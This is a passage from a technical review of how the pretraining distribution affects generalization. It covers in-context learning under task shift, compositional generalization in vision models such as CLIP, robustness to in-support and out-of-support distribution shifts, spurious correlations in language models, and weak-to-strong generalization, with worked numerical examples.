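Pretraining can cover unusual tasks by including them more often, but this has a drawback. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares task distributions with light and heavy tails. For example, a standard normal distribution produces a value more than five units from zero about once in 1.7 million draws, while a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom does so about once in 65 draws.

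The analysis separates two sources of error. The first is failure to identify the right task from the prompt, which heavier tails in the pretraining task distribution reduce when the test tasks shift. The second is the gap between performance on the pretraining sample and on new tasks. Heavier tails widen this gap, especially when pretraining data are limited, because a small sample poorly represents a distribution in which rare, extreme tasks matter. Experiments on random processes, including some with long memory, supported both predictions. A developer with few pretraining tasks may therefore do better with a narrower distribution, unless the expected shift is large.

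*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining on exactly the distribution of tasks that the model will face is not always optimal. The paper derives an exact formula for the error of linear attention in high dimensions, with one covariance matrix for the pretraining tasks and another for the test tasks. Part of the error depends on how well the two matrices align. Adding distinct pretraining tasks lowers the error when the matrices align well but can raise it when they align badly. The alignment measure also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers on linear regression.

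A cruder measure, which Letey and colleagues use only as an analogy, shows how matching can fail to be best. For each of two separate directions, the variance of the test tasks is divided by that of the pretraining tasks, and the two ratios are added. In this example, the test variances are 1.8 and 0.2, and the total pretraining variance is fixed at 2.

| Pretraining variances | Sum of ratios |
|---|---|
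| 1.8 and 0.2 (same as test) | 2.0 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 (even) | 2.0 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.6 |

A distribution between the matched and the even one gives the lowest sum, because a little extra variance in the weak direction helps more than the same amount in the strong direction. The exact formula also includes noise, prompt length and the number of tasks, so the best choice in the full model can differ.

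### From linear tasks to large models

None of these results gives a threshold for a large language model. The angle between two weight vectors is a natural measure of how much two linear tasks differ, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how much translating a sentence differs from correcting a program. Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure is unclear outside linear problems. Even in their small nonlinear tasks, the switch came at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how they sampled the parameters.

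The theorems on shared features also assume that the chosen class of networks contains the true features and that training finds the best fit. Neither assumption is easy to check in practice, and computing ν requires knowing the true features and heads. The theorems keep the features frozen after pretraining, and Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning them to future work.

Most of the in-context results vary the tasks but keep the input distribution fixed. When Goddard and colleagues instead restricted the pretraining inputs to a cap, they again saw a switch, near 105 degrees, but it was much noisier. The evidence for broad generalization is weaker for language. Kwon and colleagues cite experiments in which in-context learning generally succeeded only on in-distribution data. Under their theory, the failures on other data would occur because the tasks lie outside the span of the pretraining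 tasks, but testing this would require a way to determine that span for a text corpus.

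## Coverage of combinations of concepts

A test picture can show a new combination of concepts even when each concept was common in pretraining. For example, a dataset may contain many photographs of cats and many sketches of horses but no sketch of a cat. Such gaps are unavoidable because there are far more combinations than individual values. With 1,000 objects, 100 attributes and 100 settings, there are 1,200 values to learn but 10 million ways to combine one object, one attribute and one setting.

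*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) counts words in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and keeps the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. These words form about 1.7 trillion possible triples, so even if every caption contributed 100 triples found in no other caption, almost 98% would be missing from the collection. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports that even most of the adjective-noun pairs it checked in the same collection never occur.

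Coverage can therefore explain success on such pictures only if a model can work out the missing combinations from the ones it has seen.

### Adding and subtracting concept vectors

This is possible if the representation is linearly factored, meaning that the vector for a combination of concepts is the sum of one vector per concept. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the vectors for cat, dog and horse, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ those for photograph, painting and sketch. Write (i, j) for the vector of animal i in style j, so that (i, j) = uᵢ + vⱼ. Suppose that the training data contain six of the nine combinations. The other three follow from them:

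| | Photograph | Painting | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | seen | seen | (1,1) − (3,1) + (3,3) |
| Dog | (1,1) − (1,2) + (2,2) | seen | seen |
| Horse | seen | (2,2) − (2,3) + (3,3) | seen |

For the cat sketch, the calculation is

(1,1) − (3,1) + (3,3) = (u₁ + v₁) − (u₃ + v₁) + (u₃ + v₃) = u₁ + v₃ = (1,3)

Starting from a photographed cat, subtracting a photographed horse and adding a sketched horse gives a sketched cat.

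Uselis and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two concepts with n values each. If the representation is linearly factored, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that classifies all n(n − 2) unseen combinations correctly. With n = 100, 200 combinations would be enough for all 10,000. The theorem also requires the 2n concept vectors to span 2n − 1 dimensions, which keeps the directions that distinguish animals separate from those that distinguish styles. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible when there are too many values for the representation's dimensions.

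Which combinations the data contain also matters. The proof uses a linked pattern like the one in the table. Suppose instead that cats and dogs appear only in photographs and paintings, while horses and birds appear only in sketches and cartoons. Each animal and each style still appears in two combinations, but no sequence of additions and subtractions gives the cat sketch, because the two groups share no animal or style.

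*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule for which unseen combinations a model can extend to. It assumes that the log-probability of an image is a sum of one term per attribute, plus a constant for each combination. Each combination is encoded as a list of 0s and 1s, with a single 1 for each attribute. A model can then extend to exactly those combinations whose lists are weighted sums of the lists seen in training, with weights that add up to 1. In Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds, three of the four groups are enough to reach the fourth, with weights +1, −1 and +1. For two concepts with n values each, 2n − 1 linked combinations are enough, so one of the six in the table is redundant.

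### Why a trained head can still fail

The theorem guarantees that a correct classifier exists and that solving for the concept vectors produces it, but ordinary training may find a different classifier. When a linear head can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

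Suppose horse photographs have the vector (0, 0), cat photographs (1, 0) and horse sketches (−0.6, 1). If the representation is linearly factored, cat sketches are at (0.4, 1). A head trained on the three seen combinations puts its boundary between cats and horses at x = 0.5, so it classifies cat sketches as horses. The boundary x + 0.6y = 0.5 would classify all four combinations correctly. If horse sketches were at (0, 1) instead, the change of style would be perpendicular to the change of animal, and the boundary at x = 0.5 would classify cat sketches correctly too.

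Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a general result of this kind for concepts with two values each. They require that a head trained by gradient descent on any permitted set of combinations classifies every combination correctly, and that it predicts the same probabilities whichever set it was trained on. A representation can meet these requirements only if it is linearly factored and the directions for different concepts are perpendicular. In the same setting, these two properties are also sufficient. The requirement of identical probabilities is strict, since a model could classify every combination correctly without meeting it.

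Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study kernel models, which learn a linear readout of fixed features and approximate some very wide neural networks. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. The output for a pair (a, b) that occurs in training is then

f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

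Such a model can memorize any training set, but for an unseen pair the last term is missing, so the model can only add one value per component. This is enough to recognize an animal in any style, but not to infer that A matches C because A matches B and B matches C, since no sum of separate values for A and C expresses whether they match.

Even when a sum is the right answer, the memorized term can absorb part of what the single components should explain. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In one task, each component has a hidden number and the model has to predict the sum of two of them. Training includes every pair in which at least one component comes from a set of p values. If the hidden numbers average zero, both overall and within that set, the prediction on an unseen pair is the true sum multiplied by

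m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the features encode single components rather than whole pairs, and its maximum is 0.5. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model predicts 4 when the answer is 6. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pairs of images also gave compressed predictions, and the compression was weaker when there were more training combinations.

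Networks can also learn a shortcut from the training data. In another task, a context cue determined which of two features gave the answer, but the cue alone predicted two thirds of the training labels. The same kinds of deep network did worse than chance on the unseen combinations. They did better than chance when the training data covered more combinations and the cue was less predictive.

### Training on part of a grid

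Uselis and colleagues tested whether networks learn factored features by training ResNet-50 models from scratch on simple images, such as coloured digits and rendered objects. The images varied in two concepts with n values each, which gave an n × n grid of combinations. They trained each network on k combinations per value and tested it on the rest. The conditions favoured high scores, partly because they used test accuracy to choose the best version of each model.

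With n = 3 and k = 2, as in the table of animals, accuracy was near 100% on seen combinations but much lower on most unseen ones. It fell by about 78% for recognizing digits, but by only 3% for recognizing orientation in another dataset.

They then increased the number of images without adding combinations. With n = 3 and k = 1, increasing the number from 7,500 to 30,000, and up to 120,000 on two of the datasets, still left drops of 60–80%. This test is rather extreme because, with k = 1, every red object might be a square and every blue one a circle. A network can then name every training shape from its colour alone, and adding more such images will not expose the mistake. The result shows that more images cannot resolve an ambiguity in the combinations, but it does not show that more images are useless when the combinations are more varied.

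At a fixed dataset size, accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the number of values in the grid (n) when the training set included all but one combination per value. Adding values this way also increases the share of the grid covered in training, from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10. But accuracy also rose with n when the number of training combinations per value (k) stayed fixed, even though the share covered then falls. Showing more combinations of the same values helped too. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) had already reported a similar benefit from pairing object categories with more viewpoints without adding images. In those experiments, accuracy on the seen combinations fell because the more varied training set was harder to learn.

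To see how the features changed, Uselis and colleagues used two measurements. They trained a linear probe on examples of all combinations, which shows whether the features contain the concepts at all. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the features that a sum of concept vectors reproduces. They describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Linear structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
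|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
| 25–75% | Reaches 100% | Starts to emerge | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features contain the concepts, but a head trained only on the seen combinations often misreads the others.

The theorem gives the number of combinations needed to train a head on features that are already linearly factored. Learning such features can require far more. With n = 10, two combinations per value are enough for the head, or 20 in total, but these networks became strongly factored only when they were trained on more than three quarters of the grid, which is more than 75 combinations.

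Pretraining could still make this worthwhile, because many later tasks can use the same factored features. A developer could then fine-tune on a few combinations of concepts and rely on the features to generalize to the rest. But the model would have to learn those features from its pretraining data, and web datasets cover only a small share of the possible combinations.

Larger networks might need less coverage, though the evidence is mixed. *COGITAO* (2025) found no significant improvement on unseen combinations in a visual reasoning task when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters, but *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that compositional reasoning improved consistently with model size.

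### How factored are pretrained models?

Uselis and colleagues applied the method from their theorem to DINO models, which learn from images without labels, and to CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They estimated the concept vectors from two combinations per value and used those vectors to classify the rest. On every dataset, the best model identified at least one concept with more than 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on properties such as shape, size and orientation.

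With ordinary probes trained on the frozen features, the pretrained models consistently beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but all of them still improved when the probe's training data covered more combinations.

Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured the structure directly. After adjusting for a few dominant directions that would inflate the score, they found R² values of 0.4–0.6 for CLIP, the similar model SigLIP, and DINO, compared with a random baseline of 0.12–0.42. The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts was 0.09–0.12 (0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialized network. Models with higher R² also did better on unseen combinations. This correlation across existing models fits the theory, but better training could have improved both.

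### Unseen combinations in web data

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on natural pictures whose objects had all appeared in its pretraining data, but never all together. CLIP found these pictures from their captions about as well as it found pictures of familiar combinations. Its success rate rose with the geometric mean of the individual objects' frequencies. By this measure, a pair of objects seen a million times and 100 times is equivalent to a pair seen 10,000 times each, so one rare object can lower the success rate for the whole combination. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often different objects occur.

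The test is somewhat easier than it sounds. A picture with three objects counts as new if no pretraining picture contains all three, even if every pair of them appears together in some pretraining picture. In the main results, a search also counts as successful if the right picture is among the first ten.

Qu and Xie found that CLIP's accuracy depends on how often a pair of concepts occurs together. They generated pictures of an ImageNet class together with another object, and calculated how much more often the two words occur together in captions than their separate frequencies would predict. The correlation between this measure and CLIP's accuracy was 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of pictures whose pairs scored highest on this measure than on the 5% whose pairs scored lowest. Larger CLIP models reduced the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

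The two findings are compatible because a search can succeed by recognizing each object separately, while a classifier has to name one object even though another is present. CLIP can apparently handle many unseen pairs and still be less accurate on unusual ones.

Covering more pairs during fine-tuning helped mainly on the type of image used for fine-tuning. Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects into ImageNet photographs and found a 10-point gap between typical and unusual pairs. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but hardly changed the pattern on the generated pictures.

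Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested combinations of object and style directly. They trained CLIP models from scratch, mostly on photographs of all the test classes, and varied which other pictures they added. Every model then classified sketches of the same held-out classes, choosing among all the test classes.

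| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the other test classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside the test | 27.1% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of the other test classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches of all test classes | 44.3% |

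Training on sketches of the other test classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, which was to label every sketch as one of the classes that had sketches in training. Sketches of classes outside the test avoided this problem because those classes were not among the available answers. Even then, accuracy was 7.4 points lower than for a model trained on sketches of the held-out classes.

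The models failed almost completely on Quickdraw, a collection of very simple line drawings. One model correctly classified 50.7% of the drawings from classes it had seen in this style, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. Its training data included photographs of every class and Quickdraw drawings of some, which is a linked set of combinations. If the features had been linearly factored, adding and subtracting vectors would have given the features for the missing combinations, so the problem was the features rather than the choice of combinations.

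Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the cause, because half of them named the style. Removing the style names brought the final vectors for Quickdraw closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%. The network continued to process Quickdraw images differently in its intermediate layers, where they shared fewer important neurons with the other styles.

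## Pretraining decides what the fine-tuning data leave open

Even the largest pretraining set leaves some inputs uncovered, and a model must still produce an output for them. If the fine-tuning data do not determine that output, the pretrained parameters may determine it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining adds robustness only in such cases.

Pretraining should then improve effective robustness to out-of-support shifts, such as from photographs to sketches, but not to in-support shifts, where models fail because the fine-tuning data are biased. On the reversed photographs of indoor dogs and outdoor cats, a pretrained model may still beat a model trained from scratch, but only by as much as its higher ID accuracy predicts.

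### What gradient descent cannot change

The theoretical argument concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w that gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). With labels y of +1 or −1, the training loss is

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

where the sum runs over the training examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces w by

w + η × Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

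The change is always a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace W, every step therefore stays within W, and the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W never changes. That part has no effect on the steps either, because it adds nothing to w·x for any training input. Within W, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has at most one minimum there, and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches it from any start. This gives the theorem:

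final weights = w_data + (part of the initial weights perpendicular to W)

Here w_data depends only on the training set.

For a two-dimensional example, let x₁ measure how cat-like the fur texture is and x₂ how cat-like the pencil lines are. Photographs have no pencil lines, so their x₂ is 0. Suppose there are four photographs at (1, 0), three of cats and one of a dog, and four at (−1, 0), three of dogs and one of a cat. The loss is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 3/4 at (1, 0), which requires w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The second weight, w₂, keeps its initial value. The test picture is a sketch of a cat at (−1, 1). Its paper texture looks more like a dog's fur, but its lines look like a cat.

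| Start | Initial weights | Final weights | Probability of "cat" at (1, 0) | Probability of "cat" for the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.3, −0.2) | (1.10, −0.2) | 75% | 21% |
| Helpful pretraining | (0.5, 2) | (1.10, 2) | 75% | 71% |
| Misleading pretraining | (0.5, −2) | (1.10, −2) | 75% | 4% |

No test on photographs could distinguish these three models. The behavior in the last row could occur in practice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 were not particularly sensitive to them.

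Fine-tuning on biased data, however, can erase the benefit of pretraining. Let the label be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Let x₁ now be +1 or −1 according to the animal's apparent shape, which matches the label in 80% of the training pictures. Let x₂ be +1 indoors and −1 outdoors, which matches the label in 90%. If the two cues err independently and the training set is large, the training loss is lowest at about (ln 4, ln 9) = (1.39, 2.20). The training inputs span the whole plane, so fine-tuning to the minimum ends there from any start. When the cues disagree, the resulting model follows the setting, so it is right on 90% of ordinary pictures and 10% of the reversed ones. A pretrained start of (5, 0) would rely on shape alone and be right on 80% of both, but fine-tuning to the minimum would lower its accuracy on the reversed pictures to 10%.

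The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which requires the classes to overlap. If a linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the part of w inside W grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The perpendicular part stays fixed and gradually loses influence on any input that also has a component in W. Large networks often fit their training sets perfectly, so this case matters in practice.

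Cohen-Wang and colleagues also draw a rule about support from a theorem about span. An input can be far outside the support of the training inputs but still within their span, as the test input (50, −30) was in the earlier regression example. In logistic regression, too, pretraining can matter under an out-of-support shift only if the new inputs also leave the span.

### Four artificial shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on deep networks by altering ImageNet in four ways. When they tint an image, each pixel becomes a mix of 75% the original pixel and 25% the tint colour. The last column gives B, the largest density ratio between test and training data, calculated from their settings.

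| Shift | Training images | Test images | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half tinted in a colour specific to the class, half in a random colour | All tinted in a random colour | 2 |
| Label shift | 500 classes make up 20% of the images, the other 500 make up 80% | Proportions reversed | 4 |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | All tinted in a random colour | Not finite |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Not finite |

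They trained one vision transformer from scratch and used its accuracy at different epochs to fit the baseline. They then fine-tuned two pretrained transformers of the same size, CLIP and AugReg. Their effective robustness was close to zero on the spurious tint and the label shift, and substantial on the unseen tint and the flip. Linear probing before full fine-tuning (LP-FT) did not help on the first two shifts either.

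The two tint shifts make a particularly clean comparison because their test images come from the same process and only the training images differ. Pretraining made models more robust to random tints when the training set had no tints, but added almost no robustness when the training set had many tints and models learned from it to associate certain colours with certain classes.

The result for in-support shifts depends on fine-tuning the model far enough. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with the class names, and this zero-shot classifier was not trained on images with the spurious tint. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with a low learning rate or for few epochs, it kept substantial effective robustness even to the tint. But these settings generally gave lower accuracy on both training-like and shifted images, so a developer who tunes for ID accuracy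 would not choose them. In terms of the theorem, gradient descent had not yet reached the minimum. For the same reason, Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that combining a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one can reduce the effects of dataset bias.

### Dividing natural test sets

Natural shifts are harder to classify as in-support or out-of-support. In a comparison of 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on it, pretraining gave large gains on ImageNet Sketch but at most 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and had seen 2 billion image-text pairs, so more scale seems unlikely to fix the problem on ImageNet-V2. But an average over a natural test set combines results on in-support and out-of-support images.

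Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated them with a classifier that estimates the probability that an image comes from ImageNet and not from the shifted test set. By Bayes' rule,

p_train(x) / p_test(x) = [P(train | x) / P(test | x)] × [P(test) / P(train)]

where the last factor corrects for the different numbers of images from the two sources. They put an image in the out-of-support part if this ratio was below 0.2, that is, if the image was more than five times as likely under the test distribution. For each image, they used a classifier trained on other images.

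| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very little on either part |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |

One might suspect that the out-of-support pictures are simply harder, which leaves more room for improvement. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues re-weighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support pictures, measured by how many of the baseline models got each one wrong. The gain shrank but remained much larger than on the in-support pictures. The small in-support part of ImageNet Sketch is a more serious limitation. With 162 images, the sampling error of a single model's accuracy is about four percentage points, and averaging over 55 models does not remove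 it because they all see the same images. (Comparing models on the same images does cancel some of it.)

ImageNet-V2 fits the account less well. The classifier placed four fifths of it outside the support of ImageNet, yet pretraining gave almost no benefit there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images look too much like ImageNet for poor extrapolation to explain the drop in accuracy, and that the test set may just contain harder pictures. That is plausible, since people have trouble telling the two parts apart. But it also means that the classifier can detect differences that are irrelevant to naming the object, the same problem that makes the domain-adaptation bound loose for deep networks. A developer therefore cannot use this test alone to predict whether pretraining will help. The new inputs also have to differ in a way that causes errors, and the pretrained model has to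 handle that difference well.

### Bias and new conditions in the same task

Many real tasks involve both problems. In the satellite benchmark FMoW, the training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. Models also do worse on regions that are rare in the training data. If the account is right, pretraining should help with the later years, and a method aimed at bias should help with the rare regions.

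Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined a pretrained CLIP network with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on data balanced across groups. They measured accuracy on the region where each model did worst. Pretraining and DFR each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave more than either alone. For each method, they also listed the test images that it usually got right and models trained from scratch usually got wrong. The two lists overlapped little, and the combination corrected most of the images on both.

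This supports the idea that the two methods repair different errors. DFR was not purely a remedy for bias here, since its balanced data came from the benchmark's out-of-distribution validation set, but the small overlap is still hard to explain if both methods mainly improved the same ability.

The division was less clear in an artificial version of the experiment, where 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a class-specific tint and the test images had random tints and a black border. Pretraining was meant to help with the border, and randomizing the training tints removed the tint bias. The two methods' corrections overlapped more here, probably because every test image had both problems. Using both methods gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images but not the highest effective robustness.

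The most practical experiment concerns hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave very little effective robustness compared with training from scratch, as measured by worst-group accuracy.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a much smaller training set without the shortcut. They took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to change the hair from blond to brown or black, or the other way round. Apart from some blending at the edges of the hair, the rest of each image stayed the same. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but far less accurate, even with many more examples. The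 pretrained model also transferred better to men, who did not appear in the small set. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, worked too, though not as well.

So a small, carefully chosen dataset can be better than a large biased one if pretraining supplies the variety the small one lacks. But the whole experiment required more than 64 images, because the researchers drew the 64-image sets from a pool of 16,000 and chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 sets.

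*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) provides an independent check by comparing two models on CelebA: a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a generative classifier trained from scratch. The generative classifier models what the images in each class look like and picks the class that best explains a new image. Pretraining on 1.2 million extra labelled images improved the ResNet-50 but did not significantly close the gap in effective robustness between it and the generative classifier. This preliminary comparison suggests that pretraining can reduce the effects of bias somewhat, but that changing how the model learns from the biased data can reduce them more.

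### Learning from a few counterexamples

Research on language models seems to contradict the account. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pretraining helps with spurious correlations but does not enable models to extrapolate to unseen patterns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe almost the reverse, with pretraining helping models extrapolate but not helping with spurious correlations.

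In one of the tasks, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. In the training data, pairs that share most of their words usually have the label "entailment", so a model can do well by counting shared words. The test set HANS includes pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". In the other task, QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The corresponding test set, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT, a language model pretrained on 16 GB of text, and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but ten times as much pretraining text.

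| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining clearly helps on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues did not measure effective robustness, so part of the HANS gain could just accompany the higher ID accuracy. But another network trained from scratch reached 78.1% on MNLI and only 49.1% on HANS, so ID accuracy probably does not explain the whole gain.

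Tu and colleagues explain this by proposing that the shift is not entirely new. Among the 393,000 training pairs in MNLI, they found 727 with complete word overlap and no entailment. When they removed the non-entailment pairs with the greatest overlap, accuracy on HANS fell, and with 6.4% removed, most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop. So pretrained models learned more from the few training examples that contradicted the shortcut. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for images.

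The number of counterexamples needed depends on the pattern. QQP contains 247 pairs like those in PAWS, but they are harder to learn from than the counterexamples for HANS. With nearly 12,000 training examples from the test sets, all models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS, but most of this gain disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from QQP.

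Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that an in-support shift can still be close to out-of-support. In the spurious-tint experiment, effective robustness stayed near zero as they varied the strength of the correlation, except when 90% of the training images had the class-specific tint. They suggest that pretraining helps the model extrapolate from the few randomly tinted images in that case. They believe that the same happens on HANS, and that pretraining helps there to a limited extent without removing the underlying bias.

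This reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule less precise. In the theorem, a direction is settled as soon as the training inputs span it, but a large network can fit 727 unusual sentences individually without learning what they have in common. A finite training set can therefore leave a lot open even for inputs within its support. How much it leaves open depends on the number of counterexamples and how hard their pattern is to learn, and the account has no formula for the effect of either.

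The reply also does not explain why the gain disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed the counterexamples, even though removing them should have left more for pretraining to decide. The theorem suggests an answer. Let x₁ measure whether the first sentence really supports the second, and x₂ how many words they share. Overlap is easier to detect, so suppose every remaining training pair is at (1, 3) or (−1, −3). If the weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at a multiple of (1, 3), for instance (0.3, 0.9). A pair at (−1, 3), with high overlap but no entailment, then gets a score of −0.3 + 2.7 = 2.4, so the model confidently makes the wrong prediction. If the weights instead start at (2, 0), which strongly favours meaning over overlap, they end at (2.1, 0.3). The same pair then scores −1.2, and the prediction is correct.

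Once the counterexamples are removed, the model's starting point therefore determines how it generalizes, but a starting point without a strong bias leads to the shortcut. BERT may well lack such a bias, because it learned mainly to fill in missing words and its classification head starts from random weights. On this reading, the two groups agree more than their wording suggests. Pretraining can determine how a model extrapolates, but the model extrapolates correctly only if it learned something during pretraining that favours the right answer.

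### When the start decides whether training succeeds

Logistic regression has fixed features and a convex loss, so the initial weights cannot affect anything the data determine. Neither condition holds when training changes all layers of a network. The initial weights can then determine which features the network learns, and even whether it learns the task.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives an example of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. In the paper's theoretical setting, labels depend on the input through a single direction v in d dimensions, y = f(v·x). The function f has no overall linear or quadratic trend, which makes v hard to find. The inputs vary in every direction, so in principle the data determine v.

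A random start is almost perpendicular to v. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical correlation is about 0.01, an angle of more than 89 degrees. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to d, training from such a start makes almost no progress for large d, even with perfectly correct labels. Pretraining, modelled as principal component analysis, can place the start close enough to v for gradient descent to move towards it. The strong model can then improve on its weak supervisor until errors in the supervisor's labels stop further progress. For three example functions, the proof guarantees this only when the start is within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v, but in simulations it worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

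Here pretraining matters even when the inputs do not shift, which the logistic-regression theorem rules out. This need not conflict with the ImageNet results, because an initialization that makes the task learnable also raises ID accuracy, and effective robustness measures only the OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts. But it does show that the theorem does not fully describe what pretraining does. The paper also acknowledges other theoretical work in which weak-to-strong generalization arises without pretraining under specific conditions.

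The paper also tests language models at successive pretraining checkpoints, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Each model learned from a weaker model's labels to judge whether answers were helpful or harmless. The earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 for Pythia, did not surpass the weak supervisor. Later ones did, and their accuracy then levelled off. However, these tests trained only a linear head on frozen features. Fitting such a head is usually a convex problem, so the starting point matters little and the improvement must come mainly from the features. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the features accounted for about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy between checkpoints.

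## Diverse data and richer features

In the tests on Pythia, most of the gain from pretraining came from better features. According to the richer-features account, varied data also improves features, because the network learns more of the properties that predict the label. It therefore depends less on any one of them still predicting the label after a shift.

### Why training leaves useful features out

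Logistic regression scales each example's contribution to a gradient step by 1/(1 + exp(y w·x)). The same factor applies to neural networks trained with the same loss, with the network's score in place of w·x. The factor is 0.5 when the score is 0 but only 0.0067 when the score favours the right label by 5, so an example that the network already classifies confidently has about 75 times less influence than one with a score of 0. If fur texture alone produces such confident scores on nearly every photograph, little gradient remains for learning ear shape, even if it predicts the label just as well.

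Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, describe a thought experiment in which several features can each identify a class, and 80% of the images show all of these features while 20% lack some. If there are two features, each missing from half of the incomplete images, a network that has learned only one feature classifies 90% of the images correctly. As *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) explains, the network memorizes the remaining 10% without learning the other feature, because too few examples still require it. Different training runs can end up with different features. For example, ten independently trained ResNet-34 networks recognized cars in different ways.

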